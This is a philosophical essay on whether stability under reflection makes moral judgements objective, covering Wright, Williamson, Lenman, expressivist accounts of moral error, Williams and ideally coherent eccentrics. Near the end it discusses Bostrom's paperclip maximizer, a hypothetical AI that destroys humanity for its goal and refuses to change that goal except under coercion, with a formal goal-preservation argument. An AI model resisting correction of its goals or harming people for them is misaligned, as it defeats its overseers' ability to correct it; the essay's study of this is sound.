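Wright does not think that superassertible truth makes an area of talk objective. In the 1990s his standard comparison was comedy. People argue about whether a joke is funny and sometimes change their minds on a second hearing. If the judgement that a joke is funny would stay justified through any further consideration, then it is true, yet hardly anyone is a realist about jokes. On this view, showing that moral judgements can be true in this way shows only that they are no worse off than judgements about jokes.

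Wright (2022), in *Deflating inflationism?*, no longer thinks superassertibility suitable for comedy or basic taste, because the idea of improving one's information is hard to apply there. Someone who has heard a joke twenty times knows it very well but no longer laughs, and it is hard to say whether her state is an improvement. This removes his original example, but others can replace it. Douglas Edwards, whose book Wright is discussing, proposes that truth in social and institutional matters is superassertibility. The claim that a certain banknote was legal tender in 1950 may be beyond future challenge, even though the note was legal tender only because people treated it as such. Wright's revision also raises a difficulty for ethics. He granted in 1995 that people can recognize moral refinement only by using their moral sensibilities, so it is not obvious that moral improvement is a much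 clearer notion than comic improvement.

Wright uses further marks to separate more objective areas of talk from less objective ones. One is whether truths in the area could lie beyond all possible evidence. He supposes that moral truths could not, and in such areas the other marks become important.

An area has cognitive command if we can know in advance that any disagreement in it, unless it results from vagueness, involves some cognitive shortcoming. Wright compares opinions to photographs. If two photographs represent the same scene in incompatible ways, something went wrong with a camera or with its use. Barton, in *Warrant and Objectivity*, imagines a class of students who copy a sculpture with a mechanical device. If their copies differ, and neither the students nor the devices were at fault, the sculpture must have been changing shape, perhaps because it was soft clay. Similarly,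 blameless disagreement is a sign that an area lacks a firm subject matter.

Width of cosmological role is how much the facts in an area explain apart from people's opinions about them. Ice on a pond explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, and also why the goldfish gather at the bottom, why a person who steps on it falls over, and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero.

The Euthyphro contrast is named after Plato's dialogue, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. Barton's modern example is legal guilt. A defendant is legally guilty if and only if a court finds him so by due process, and the verdict seems to make him guilty. But the court can only try to discover whether he committed the act. Similarly, stability under reflection makes a value objective on the definition reading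 of the proposal, but is only a sign that the value is objective on the evidence reading.

| | Comedy | Morals | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must disagreement involve a cognitive shortcoming? | Nothing seems to guarantee it | Disputed | Yes, on a realist view |
| Do the facts explain much besides opinions? | Little, except through people's amusement | Disputed | Yes: mass explains orbits and tides |
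| Does the best opinion follow the facts or make them? | It seems to make them | Disputed | It follows them |

Wright thinks the anti-realist is probably right that moral discourse lacks cognitive command. Many moral disputes involve ignorance, confusion or prejudice, but a realist has to show that all moral disputes must. People disagree about mercy-killing, sexual morality and the status of animals, both within and between cultures, and it is not clear that one side has always reasoned badly or missed a fact. Wright adds that this is no argument for tolerance. Someone who sees nothing wrong with cruelty may have a moral shortcoming even if he has no cognitive one, though only people with moral commitments of their own can recognize it.

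He also finds it hard to think of anything that happens to goldfish or thermometers because someone has an obligation. Realists have offered social examples instead. Joshua Cohen argued in *The Arc of the Moral Universe* (1997) that the injustice of slavery contributed to its end, because slavery conflicted with the interests of enslaved people, who resisted it. If Cohen is right, a moral fact had some effects that did not come about through people's moral opinions. A sceptic can reply that the conflict of interests is the explanation, and that calling slavery unjust adds nothing to it. The reply is weaker if injustice partly consists in such conflicts, as Cohen thinks.

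The Euthyphro contrast is hard to apply to morals because one must first describe the best judge. If she only has to be knowledgeable and consistent, her verdicts might be repugnant. If she must also be kind and fair, we need some moral truths to select her, and her verdicts can't be what makes those truths true. The marks of objectivity can also conflict, as they do for colour. Wright thinks there is a case that the judgements of normal observers help determine a thing's colour, yet colours explain a good deal in botany and insect behaviour. So the question of whether an area of talk is objective may not have a single answer, even for one area.

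### Williamson on rhubarb

Williamson argued that cognitive command is trivial, because every area in which statements can be true or false has it. Suppose one person thinks that rhubarb is delicious and another thinks that it is disgusting. The opinions can't both be true, because rhubarb can't be both delicious and disgusting. Holding an untrue opinion is a cognitive shortcoming, so the dispute must involve one, and reasoning alone is enough to establish this. If the argument works, matters of taste have cognitive command just as physics does.

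Wright answers that "not both opinions are true" does not imply that a particular one is untrue, unless one assumes classical logic. He compares the dispute with one about a shade on the border between red and purple. Either verdict on the shade is permissible, and there may be no fact that makes one mistaken. Williamson can improve his argument by assuming that nobody is at fault and deriving a contradiction. Wright accepts the derivation, which shows that we must not assert that nobody is at fault. But concluding that somebody is at fault requires cancelling a double negation, which Wright does not allow in such cases. We therefore lack the positive assurance that somebody is at fault that cognitive command requires in the dispute about rhubarb.

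This saves the distinction but conflicts with the ordinary view of such disputes. Wright (2006), in *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, describes that view as being that nobody is wrong, which no one may assert if his own reply is right. His other reply is easier to accept. Where any truth must be detectable, anyone with an untrue opinion must have gone wrong in forming it, and others could in principle spot the fault without first taking sides on the question. That is plausible for a dispute about arithmetic, but making it plausible for one about rhubarb would take a good deal of argument, which Williamson doesn't provide in his few lines on the matter.

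Williamson also objected that truth has to be the same everywhere, because people combine statements from different areas. "Either lying is wrong or the pond is frozen" is true if either half is, so the same notion of truth must apply to both halves. Wright replies by comparing truth to identity. The word "same" has one meaning, but this is the same table as yesterday's because of its continuity in space and time, while two lines have the same direction because they are parallel. Likewise, "true" may have one meaning even if lasting justification makes moral statements true and something else makes statements about ponds true.

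### Stability as a human need

James Lenman thinks stability matters for a different reason. In *The Politics of the Self*, Lenman (2009) imagines creatures called Anchorites, who live alone on a large planet, take no interest in one another and so need no shared morality. He then imagines Super-Anchorites, who are also indifferent to their own pasts and futures. Each cares only about the present moment and lives on plankton, which is plentiful everywhere, so its attitudes don't need to last. Human beings need attitudes that hold reasonably steady over time because they depend on what their earlier selves did about exams, savings and friendships, and can regret it for decades.

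In an example Lenman takes from G. K. Chesterton, a man who wants a blue world paints one blade of grass a day. He makes slow progress, but he would make none if his favourite colour changed every day. Lenman thinks a man who kept changing his mind like this would be living badly, even if his logic were sound. Derek Parfit's Russian nobleman, a young idealist, has a graver problem. He means to give away the estate he will inherit, but expects to be a conservative by the time he gets it. His younger and older selves would each despise the other's choices. Lenman suggests he look for a life both could respect, but admits there may not be one.

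On this view, reflection aims at a life that can bear one's own survey, a standard Lenman takes from Hume. Lenman describes a person who pursues such a life as trying to achieve a certain condition more than to find something out. Stability is a good that creatures like us need to live with ourselves, and a shared outlook is a similar good for living with other people. Stability therefore need not be evidence of an independent value, nor does it make a value true.

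Lenman thinks that stability makes attitudes look somewhat objective. Someone who has long liked blue things can give the vase's color as his reason for choosing it, while someone whose likings change at random can say only that he felt like it. But a long-standing liking for blue is still plainly a preference.

Lenman does not treat stability as overriding either. He imagines Derek, who becomes a neo-Nazi as a teenager and later begins to see the ideology as hateful nonsense. It would be stupid of Derek to remain a neo-Nazi for the sake of consistency, just as it would be stupid of a traveller to keep going the wrong way on the grounds that people who keep turning round never arrive. The young Derek would have despised the decent man he became, and Lenman thinks the older Derek can dismiss that contempt as unreasonable. In doing so he relies on his present values, since he cannot judge from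 outside all of them. If Derek had stayed a neo-Nazi all his life, perfectly content, Lenman would still condemn him for failing to care about the people he hated.

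## Whether retained beliefs can be false and abandoned ones true

The contented neo-Nazi in Lenman's example keeps his views for life, and nearly everyone else would say that he is wrong. Stability under reflection is not sufficient for truth if a stable belief can be false, and it is not necessary if a person can lose a true belief by reflecting well. Realists can easily accept both possibilities, because they think the moral facts don't depend on what anyone would believe after reflection. Expressivists can also say that the neo-Nazi is wrong, but they have a much harder time explaining how someone could think that she might be wrong in the same way.

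### Error without moral facts

Someone who says "I think the grass is green, but I might be mistaken" means that her belief may not match the grass. Expressivists can't explain "I think stealing is wrong, but I might be mistaken" in the same way, because they hold that the judgement is a kind of disapproval and doesn't represent anything. Bex-Priestley (2018) points out in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism* that a person who wants the cat to be on the mat when it isn't is unsatisfied, but she hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

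Expressivists can explain other people's errors more easily than our own. Many expressivists hold a deflationary theory of truth, on which calling a claim true is just another way of making it. A woman who disapproves of eating meat can then call the opposite opinion false, which expresses her disapproval again. But Gamester (2022), in *Fallibility without Facts*, notes that this gives her no way to doubt herself, because she can only call opinions false if she already rejects them.

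In *Ruling Passions* (1998), Blackburn argues that a person can doubt whether her opinion would survive improvements to her outlook. She admires being informed, imaginative and coherent, among other qualities, and she knows that people who aren't form bad opinions and that she may fall short too. To think that she might be wrong about eating meat, for example, is to think that she might change her mind if she knew more about animals or imagined their lives more vividly. She can examine any part of her outlook, but only by relying on the rest of it.

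Her improved self might not be satisfied either. Bex-Priestley imagines a man who thinks the 2003 invasion of Iraq was wrong and who admires Irene, a better informed and more sensitive observer. Irene may admire Jon, who may admire Karen. If the series ends with someone who would not change anything about herself, the man is wondering whether she would agree with him. If it never ends, he is wondering whether there is a point after which everyone in it would agree with him.

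This fits much ordinary doubt. A man who worries that he has been unfair to his brother probably worries that he has missed something, and he would try to find out what.

### Egan's argument

In *Gibbardian Humility*, Lenman (2014) describes two people who disagree about whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end. Call them Ruth, who thinks it is wrong, and Tom, who thinks it isn't. Neither is mistaken about any relevant fact. Ruth admires people who are imaginative and considerate, and becoming more like them would not change her mind. Tom respects only opinions that a person would keep through great suffering, and his opinion passes that test. Each view is stable by its holder's own standards.

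Ruth can easily think that Tom's belief is both stable and mistaken. She rejects his opinion, and she believes, as a matter of psychology, that no change he would accept as an improvement would remove it. But when she tries to think the same about herself, she runs into the following argument:

1. A fundamental error is a belief that is both stable and mistaken.
2. On Blackburn's account, a belief of hers is mistaken only if some improving change would lead her to abandon it.
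3. If the belief is stable, no improving change would lead her to abandon it.
4. So none of her beliefs can be a fundamental error.

Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), builds an objection to quasi-realism on this result. He argues that three claims conflict:

- *No smugness:* nobody has a guarantee, before looking at any evidence, against a kind of moral error that others can make.
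- *Fundamental fallibility:* people's stable moral beliefs can be mistaken.
- *First-person immunity:* each person has a guarantee against fundamental error in her own case.

Blackburn said it would be "unpardonably smug" to exempt himself from the defects he saw in others, so he has a strong reason to accept *no smugness*. *Fundamental fallibility* seems hard to deny if we imagine an ideally coherent Caligula who thinks torturing people is the thing to do. Yet Blackburn's account of error seems to imply *first-person immunity*. Egan allows that the account explains many of our worries about moral error and thinks it fails only for fundamental errors.

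### Improvements and apparent improvements

Blackburn (2009), in *Truth and a Priori Possibility*, denies that he is committed to *first-person immunity*. His main point, quoted in Ridge's and Bex-Priestley's papers, is that Egan's argument uses "improving change" in two senses. Egan officially defines a stable belief as one that would survive every change the believer would *regard* as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, a belief is mistaken if it would not survive changes that *are* improvements. A stable belief could therefore be mistaken, because the believer might fail to recognize an improvement.

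Suppose a man admires sensitivity but grew up thinking of tears as weakness. He thinks parents should ignore a crying child, and he would resist any change that made him more easily moved. His opinion may survive every change he would recognize as an improvement, even though becoming more easily moved might give him more of the sensitivity he admires. He can coherently worry that he has such a blind spot.

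Sebastian Köhler replied in 2015 that Blackburn still had not said what state of mind "I might be stably mistaken" expresses. If Ruth thinks her belief about eggs is stable, she thinks it would survive every change she considers an improvement. To think it might be mistaken, she must approve of some process of change and think the belief might not survive it. But the changes she approves of are the ones she considers improvements, so Köhler concludes she can't consistently think her belief is stable and also think it might be mistaken.

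The man with the blind spot is a counterexample to Köhler's argument as it stands, since he approves of becoming more sensitive but would not recognize some of the changes that would make him so. The argument can be repaired by calling a belief stable if it would survive every change that is an improvement by the believer's own standards, correctly applied. The man cannot think that one of his own beliefs is both stable and mistaken, though he can think this of one of Caligula's. He can also doubt his standards, but on Blackburn's account this only means thinking that improvement might lead him to revise them. Blackburn's distinction therefore narrows the immunity but does not remove it.

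### What would happen and what could happen

Ridge also denies *first-person immunity*, but by distinguishing "would" from "could". A person can believe that her pen would fall if she dropped it and also admit that she could drop it without its falling. Her belief is about situations much like the actual one, while her admission allows for anything she has not ruled out with complete certainty, including a fairy who holds up the pen.

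Similarly, Ruth can believe that no improvement would change her mind about eggs and still allow that one could. Ridge's own example is the belief that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. He can't imagine evidence that would rationally lead him to reject it, but he thinks this may be a failure of imagination. He might be very confident that a moral saint whose testimony he trusted would not contradict him, and still give some probability to the saint doing so.

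This reply works only if Ruth is less than certain that her belief is stable. Ridge therefore considers a belief that no possible series of improvements could overturn, which he calls hyper-stable. An expressivist who judges that her belief is hyper-stable can't also think it might be mistaken. Ridge accepts that this is smug, but he blames her and not expressivism, because she was already smug in claiming such certainty. He thinks nobody should be that sure of any substantive moral judgement, if only because able philosophers have argued that nothing is good at all.

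Ridge's argument depends on expressivists being able to explain degrees of confidence in moral judgements, and it is not clear that they can. Michael Smith has argued that they cannot distinguish how certain someone is of a judgement from how important its subject is or how well the judgement stands up to new information. For example, someone may be nearly certain that a white lie is slightly wrong, and much less certain that eating meat is very wrong. A desire can vary in strength and in how long it lasts, but it isn't obvious what else about it could correspond to certainty. Ridge assumes that someone will find an answer and describes his paper as reducing two problems to one.

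Bex-Priestley thinks that the asymmetry remains even if Ruth isn't certain of anything. She need only suppose that one of her judgements may be stable without her knowing it and ask what would follow. He argues that an expressivist must accept this conditional:

> Necessarily, if my judgement is stable, then it is true.

Ruth may have no idea whether her judgement about eggs is stable, but on the expressivist account she has to think that it is true if it is stable. To deny this, she would have to think it possible that the judgement both must survive the changes she approves of and might not survive them. She doesn't have to think that Tom's view is true if it is stable, and a realist doesn't have to think this about anyone's view.

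Ridge anticipated a similar objection. He replied that if he imagines becoming much more dogmatic, he can use his actual standards to judge that his dogmatic self would be wrong. But this reply concerns judgements he would hold if he changed. Bex-Priestley asks about a judgement that Ridge actually holds and that is already stable. Ridge has no other standards by which to criticize that judgement, so Bex-Priestley seems to be right that some immunity from error remains.

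### Whether the asymmetry matters

If expressivists must accept *first-person immunity*, they have to give up one of Egan's other two claims. Bex-Priestley describes two ways to give up *fundamental fallibility*. An expressivist could hope that everyone who reflected long enough would reach the same conclusions, or say that Caligula's judgements are true relative to his outlook. Bex-Priestley is unwilling to say that Caligula speaks the truth, so he gives up *no smugness* instead.

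Bex-Priestley claims a guarantee only that Ruth could correct any false moral belief she has by steps she would accept. Her view about eggs could still be false, and she might be no better a judge than Tom. She may well think that everyone she has met could correct their beliefs this way too, but in their case she needs evidence. Bex-Priestley argues that ordinary people lose nothing by this, since they don't think about what they can know before looking at any evidence, and they can still doubt any particular opinion.

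He also thinks realists are worse off. A realist will say that something is wrong with Caligula's ability to detect moral facts, but Caligula could say the same about hers, and any reason she gives for trusting her own ability is likely to rely on it. An expressivist can answer that she can't coherently think of herself as a hopeless inquirer. But this isn't evidence that she is a good one, and if Caligula is also an expressivist, he can't coherently think of himself as hopeless either. Ridge similarly argues that anyone who accepts quasi-realism can infer that they have the same guarantee. If Ruth and Tom are quasi-realists whose stable views conflict, each may conclude that their own view is true. Ruth can say only that Tom has reasoned coherently to a false conclusion.

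Lenman asks whether this asymmetry is smugness. He thinks of smugness as a vice in moral conversation, whose opposite is a craven lack of confidence. People who live together have to discuss which moral standards to share, and they should not demand more willingness to change from others than they show themselves. Ruth can respect this rule when she talks to Tom, whatever she thinks would follow if her view were stable. By talking to him at all, she also normally implies that their disagreement may not be fundamental. Lenman thinks human disagreements are seldom fundamental, since even deep ones usually arise against a background of massive agreement.

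To consider fundamental disagreement, Lenman imagines the Others, clever creatures in a remote galaxy whose moral beliefs strike us as alien and rather horrible. Because we don't need to find a way of living with them, he sees little point in calling them wrong and prefers to say they are just very different. In their case, he no longer insists on *fundamental fallibility*.

Lenman does condemn the lifelong neo-Nazi, though, whose views might be just as stable as those of the Others. The difference seems to be that the neo-Nazi lives among people he could harm. If one of the Others moved in next door, we would have a reason to start calling its beliefs wrong, even though they had not changed. This makes sense as advice about when to criticize someone, but it is odd as an account of who is mistaken. Lenman could reply that the oddness troubles only those who want more objectivity than moral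 conversation requires. He worries that people may become isolated from one another. He does not think moral truth is independent enough of us for people to be isolated from it in the way that Egan imagines.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons hold that quasi-realists need not make sense of certain thoughts about fundamental error, because these thoughts are metaethical and quasi-realists aim to preserve only moral ones. But suppose someone wonders whether this is true: "No improvement I would accept would change my opinion that eating meat is permissible, but eating meat is wrong." The first half is about psychology and the second is an ordinary moral claim, so it is hard to see which part is metaethical. Horgan and Timmons also deny that the resulting attitude towards others is objectionably smug, and Lenman's and Bex-Priestley's arguments give this claim some support.

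Gamester considers all these replies inadequate and describes more precisely how improvement can affect a judgement. A person's outlook is a *stable-point* for a judgement if it includes the judgement and the judgement has what Ridge calls each-stage stability. The outlook is an *unstable-point* if, whichever opinion she had reached, further improvement could always reverse it. Ruth is at a stable-point for the judgement that opening an egg at the big end is wrong, and Tom is at one for the judgement that it isn't.

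Gamester answers the charge of smugness by appealing to indeterminacy. If Ruth's and Tom's outlooks are both reasonable but disagree fundamentally, it may be indeterminate which of them is right, and then Ruth isn't immune to an error that Tom has made. This treats them equally, but Ruth presumably has to stop saying that Tom is simply wrong. The answer helps less with Caligula, because an expressivist who still wants to call him mistaken must judge his outlook unreasonable, and Caligula would not agree.

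Allowing for fundamental error makes little practical difference to realists. If Ruth is a realist, she can think that her view about eggs may be both stable and false. But no investigation that she would accept as an improvement could reveal the error to her, so she can't act on this possibility. Expressivists can't allow that their own stable views may be false, but they can allow for every doubt that someone could resolve by further reflection. The debate does show that stability is not sufficient for truth in general, unless one accepts that Caligula's beliefs are true or denies that they would be stable.

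### Giving up a true belief

Reflection can also lead a person to abandon a true belief. Suppose a man thinks he ought to look after his ageing mother. A friend argues that nobody has an obligation he did not agree to, and that the man never agreed to be born or brought up. The man checks the argument, finds nothing wrong with it, and dismisses his belief as a sentimental prejudice. But the argument is bad, because if its premise were true, he would also have no obligation to avoid injuring strangers, since he never agreed to that either.

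On Egan's statement of Blackburn's account, the man's original belief was mistaken if accepting the argument was an improving change. An expressivist can avoid this result by using Blackburn's distinction between regarding a change as an improvement and its being one. The man thought the change was an improvement, but it wasn't, because his new principle conflicts with other things he believes. He could discover this by using standards he already accepts.

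Evidence that is accurate but misleading is harder to deal with. A nurse rightly believes that doctors should tell patients the truth about their condition. She then reads a careful study in which patients who heard the truth did much worse, and she changes her mind. Years later, she finds out that the doctors in the study had broken the news brutally, and returns to her original view. Reading the study improved her information but led her to give up a true belief, so true beliefs don't always survive such improvements.

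Expressivists should therefore say that a belief is mistaken only if improvement would eventually remove it for good. Lenman suggests a similar condition when he says the change of mind should itself be robust against further improvements. In Gamester's terms, the nurse was not at a stable-point when she first held her belief, but she may have reached one later. On this view, a true belief need not be stable from the start, as long as the person would recover it. Superassertibility also allows for such cases, since it requires only that the warrant last from some state of information onwards.

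A realist can say that the nurse lost a true belief and later regained it, and that she might never have regained it if all the further evidence had misled her. An expressivist can think this about the nurse, provided their standards differ, but not about herself, for the same reason that she can't think of herself as stably mistaken.

People sometimes keep a true belief by resisting reasons against it. Chamberlain, in *Moral realism, quasi-realism and moral steadfastness*, discusses someone who thinks that homosexuality is permissible and knows that a huge number of people disagree, many of them without disputing any non-moral fact. It seems rational for her to stay just as confident. But if she calculated an 18% tip on a $45 bill as $8.10 and found that her friends all got $8.20, she would probably become less confident, even though she was right. Chamberlain also cites studies by Jonathan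 Haidt in which people often kept their moral judgements even when they recognized that they could not justify them. The man with the ageing mother might likewise have kept his belief and concluded that the argument must have a false premise, even if he could not say which one.

Chamberlain thinks this counts against realists who compare moral knowledge to mathematical knowledge, since the comparison suggests that people should become less confident when many others disagree. He argues that quasi-realism better explains why steadfastness is often rational. Realists can answer, as James Fritz and Tristram McPherson suggest, that moral beliefs are subject to moral pressures, and that it would be wrong even to seriously consider becoming homophobic. But a convinced homophobe can be steadfast too. If people keep a belief by refusing to reconsider it, that is not evidence that the belief would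 survive reflection, let alone that it is true.

### Knowledge that reflection destroys

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge". He was interested in thick concepts, such as treachery, courage and chastity, which both describe and evaluate an action. He imagined a "hypertraditional" society whose members use such concepts confidently and seldom ask general questions about them. They apply the concepts carefully and withdraw a judgement if they find they had the facts wrong. Williams thought such people could have ethical knowledge.

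Suppose a grandmother in this society knows that her nephew's marriage was dishonourable. Her granddaughter begins to ask why honour of this kind should matter, and eventually she can no longer use the word seriously. She has lost the concept she would need to hold her grandmother's belief, which is different from finding the belief false or becoming less sure of it. Williams thought the more abstract ideas that replace such concepts do not give people knowledge in the same way, so the granddaughter ends up with less ethical knowledge than her grandmother had.

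The nurse could recover her belief by learning more, but the granddaughter probably cannot, because learning more about honour is likely to make it seem stranger. Williams did not think a society could deliberately return to an unreflective state. But he did not think losing ethical knowledge was always regrettable, since people who lose it may gain knowledge about history and human nature.

A realist can interpret the case in two ways. The marriage may really have been dishonourable, and the granddaughter may have lost her sensitivity to this, much as someone can lose an ear for music. Or there may never have been any such value, in which case the grandmother knew only the local customs. Many modern readers would prefer the second interpretation for family honour, but they might prefer the first if the lost concept were gratitude or loyalty. Reflection has removed the concept in either case,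 so a realist needs another reason to choose between them.

An expressivist will find it difficult to agree that the granddaughter has lost a truth. On the deflationary theory, saying it is true that the marriage was dishonourable amounts to saying that it was dishonourable, and anyone who has given up the concept will not say this. Williams compares such concepts to school slang that only pupils may use. If "Weeds" is the pupils' name for a building, an outsider can report that a pupil truly said that Robertson is at Weeds, though he may not use the name himself. An expressivist might try to say in the same way that the grandmother spoke truly, but the cases differ because the outsider can also say in his own words where Robertson is. The granddaughter can describe the marriage in her own words, but they will not express the disapproval that her grandmother's judgement contained.

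Williams's conclusion also depends on his view that reflection does not replace old ethical knowledge with new. The history of slavery suggests that it sometimes can. People once used the concept of a natural slave with confidence, and many of those who gave it up seem to have learned that slavery is wrong. Williams might say that they gained conviction rather than knowledge, but he would then need to explain why the grandmother's judgement about the marriage counts as knowledge and their judgement about slavery does not.

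## Preferences that survive reflection

Preferences can survive reflection as firmly as beliefs can, which is the main objection to using stability to tell objective values from preferences. A liking for vanilla may survive any amount of reflection, and philosophers have imagined agents whose much stranger aims would too. Sharon Street calls these agents "ideally coherent eccentrics". They have repugnant or bizarre values but know all the facts and are perfectly consistent.

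### Five lasting preferences

The woman who prefers vanilla to chocolate can find out what both contain, what her friends like and how she came by her taste. Suppose she learns that she likes vanilla because her grandmother always served it. This explains the preference but gives her no reason to drop it, since she never thought vanilla deserved to be preferred. The preference doesn't conflict with her other attitudes either. It is therefore stable but not a belief, so the classifier reading is wrong to treat every stable attitude as a belief. Someone who accepts one of the other readings might reply that this taste survives reflection only because so little depends on it.

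Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) describes a preference with far higher stakes. Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent anorexic who would rather starve to death than have a figure plump enough to keep her alive. She has no illusions about her weight or about what starvation will do to her. She may love her family and want to finish her degree, but she ranks both below being thin, so her preferences don't contradict each other. Real patients often have false beliefs about their bodies, and starvation affects how people think. Still, psychiatrists describe anorexia as egosyntonic, meaning that patients tend to endorse their symptoms and see them as consistent with their other goals.

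The anorexic is a problem for anyone who defines a person's good as what she would want after reflection. Brandt, for example, would have to call her desire rational if no information could weaken it. Gibbard can call it irrational, but as an expressivist he is then expressing his own acceptance of norms against starving oneself for a figure, not claiming to have found a flaw in her reasoning.

Gibbard also invented the ideally coherent Caligula, whom Street counts among her eccentrics. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) describes him as seeking to maximize the suffering in the world. He imagines his victims' pain perfectly and uses this to choose his methods, which makes him a counterexample to the common view that a torturer would stop if he really imagined his victim's pain. Asking how he would like to be tortured himself has no effect, because his own suffering would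 add to the total. The case suggests that information and imagination turn many people against cruelty only because those people already care about something that cruelty damages.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a hedonist who cares equally about all his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but he never minds it in advance, so he would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He doesn't believe that pain hurts less on Tuesdays or that someone else will feel it. Ranking pains partly by the day of the week is arbitrary, but it isn't obviously inconsistent. Parfit concludes that some preferences are irrational even though they involve no false belief.

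The remaining case is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent machine whose only final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn the Earth into paperclips, along with the people who built it. It may understand human suffering and moral philosophy better than any human, but it uses this knowledge only to predict who will get in its way. It has no other final goal for this one to conflict with. It may have this goal only because a paperclip company was the first to build such a machine, not because anyone thought paperclips especially valuable.

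The example assumes what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because of this assumption. It argues that knowledge and values are not as separate as the thesis requires, since they evolved together in living organisms and both serve survival and growth. This is some reason to doubt that such a machine will ever exist, but the objection only requires that one be possible. It therefore needs only a weak version of the thesis, on which a given level of intelligence and a given goal can occur together in some environments. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller et al., 2020) distinguishes this version from a strong one, on which intelligence and goals can combine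 freely in any environment.

### Why an agent keeps its aims

Yudkowsky explains the stability of such aims with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi doesn't want to kill anyone, and someone offers him a pill that would make him want to. He refuses because he knows he would kill people after taking it, and he now thinks that would be terrible. He might be delighted afterward to have taken the pill, but he decides by the preferences he has now.

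A paperclip maximizer that considers switching to thumbtacks is in the same position. As Miller and colleagues point out, it needs a criterion for deciding which final goal is better, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Write *U* for its present measure of success and *V* for the measure it would adopt. It has a reason to switch only if

E[U | adopt V] > E[U | keep U],

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose it expects a million paperclips if it keeps its goal, and a thousand paperclips and a billion thumbtacks if it switches. It will keep its goal, because *U* gives the thumbtacks no weight.

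Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would also be able to reflect on its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that it could and thinks it sometimes would. But a paperclip maximizer that asked whether to keep making paperclips would normally answer yes, because stopping would mean fewer paperclips.

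There are exceptions. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, capturing the paperclip maximizer and demanding that it rewrite its own goal. The maximizer will comply if that leads to more paperclips than refusing. Miller and colleagues mention agents whom others treat worse for being rational, and agents whose final goal is partly to be irrational. These exceptions don't help the proposal much. The paperclip maximizer gives up its goal to get more paperclips, without having found anything wrong with wanting them.

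The story about the pill shows why an agent would refuse a change that it could foresee and prevent. It doesn't show that Gandhi's pacifism would survive everything he might learn, since he could read a history of some war and come to think that killing is sometimes justified. Whether an aim survives new information depends on whether it rests on beliefs that could turn out to be false. Gandhi's pacifism may partly rest on beliefs about what violence achieves, but the paperclip maximizer's goal, by stipulation, doesn't rest on any belief, which is why it passes both tests.

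Final goals are Yudkowsky's main example of what he calls a "reflectively consistent degree of freedom". This means that a system could have any of several properties, and whichever one it has, it will, other things being equal, choose only new designs that keep that property. He thinks prior probabilities and some ways of making decisions behave similarly.

He contrasts these properties with faults that a self-improving system would correct without help, such as difficulty with General Relativity, losing to humans at poker or crashing at the sight of a dolphin. A system that wants human flourishing and one that wants paperclips both have reason to get their physics right, since a bad prediction could make either one fail. Wanting paperclips causes no such failure, because the system measures its success by the paperclips it makes. On this view, a sufficiently good reasoner will discover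 General Relativity from almost any starting point, but intelligence alone won't lead it to value flourishing.

### The objection in steps

The argument against the proposal runs as follows:

1. An aim like Caligula's could survive full and careful reflection.
2. Caligula's aim has no objective value.
3. If stability under reflection were sufficient for objectivity, any aim that survived such reflection would have objective value.
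4. So stability under reflection is not sufficient for objectivity.

The conclusion leaves open whether stability is necessary. A merely possible Caligula is enough to refute the proposal if stability is supposed to define objectivity. If stability is only evidence of objectivity, its strength depends partly on how often attitudes without an objective basis also survive reflection. Suppose nine in ten attitudes to objective values would survive, but so would eight in ten of the others. Learning that an attitude was stable would then raise the odds that its value was objective by only an eighth. Invented cases like Caligula's don't show how many attitudes without an objective basis survive in human beings, but ordinary tastes suggest that the figure isn't very low.

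Few people reject the second premise, and the third only spells out what "sufficient" means, so most of the dispute is about the first. Michael Smith, for example, hopes that the desires of all rational people would converge, which requires that such a Caligula be impossible.

### Whether the eccentrics are coherent

Street argues that Parfit's description of the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays leaves out too much. She imagines Hortense, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and will cancel. She might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but on Tuesday she will remember the plan and try to escape. Street calls her "a person at war with herself". Petersen thinks she looks more like two agents in one body than one agent with a quirky preference.

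All week, including on Tuesdays, Hortense is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This general attitude stays the same, but her attitude to a particular operation changes once it is no longer in the future, and that is her trouble. If she wants to be able to carry out her plans, this change gives her a reason to get rid of the indifference, or at least to pay for the anaesthetic.

Street also describes a coherent version of the case. An odd evolutionary history has made a man called Indy feel detached from pain every Tuesday, much as a Buddhist monk might from the heat of burning coals. He doesn't mind Tuesday pain, whether it is past, present or future. His attitudes are consistent, but they aren't very eccentric either. Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, points out that if Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it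 was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preference may just be the common one for having pains when they won't make him suffer.

Chappell proposes a purer case, in which pain feels the same every day and the man's indifference depends on the idea of Tuesday itself. If he mistakenly thinks it is Wednesday, pain is as agonizing as ever. Suppose he must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, from a machine that also makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he really does have the preference that Parfit described, and Chappell finds him no less irrational.

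But Chappell doesn't identify any contradiction in this man's attitudes. If there is none, he must be irrational for some reason other than incoherence, and he might well keep his preference through any amount of reflection. This would support Parfit against Street, but it would also support the first premise. Anyone who rejects that premise needs to find an incoherence in every possible eccentric, including the paperclip maximizer, whose preference doesn't change with the day of the week.

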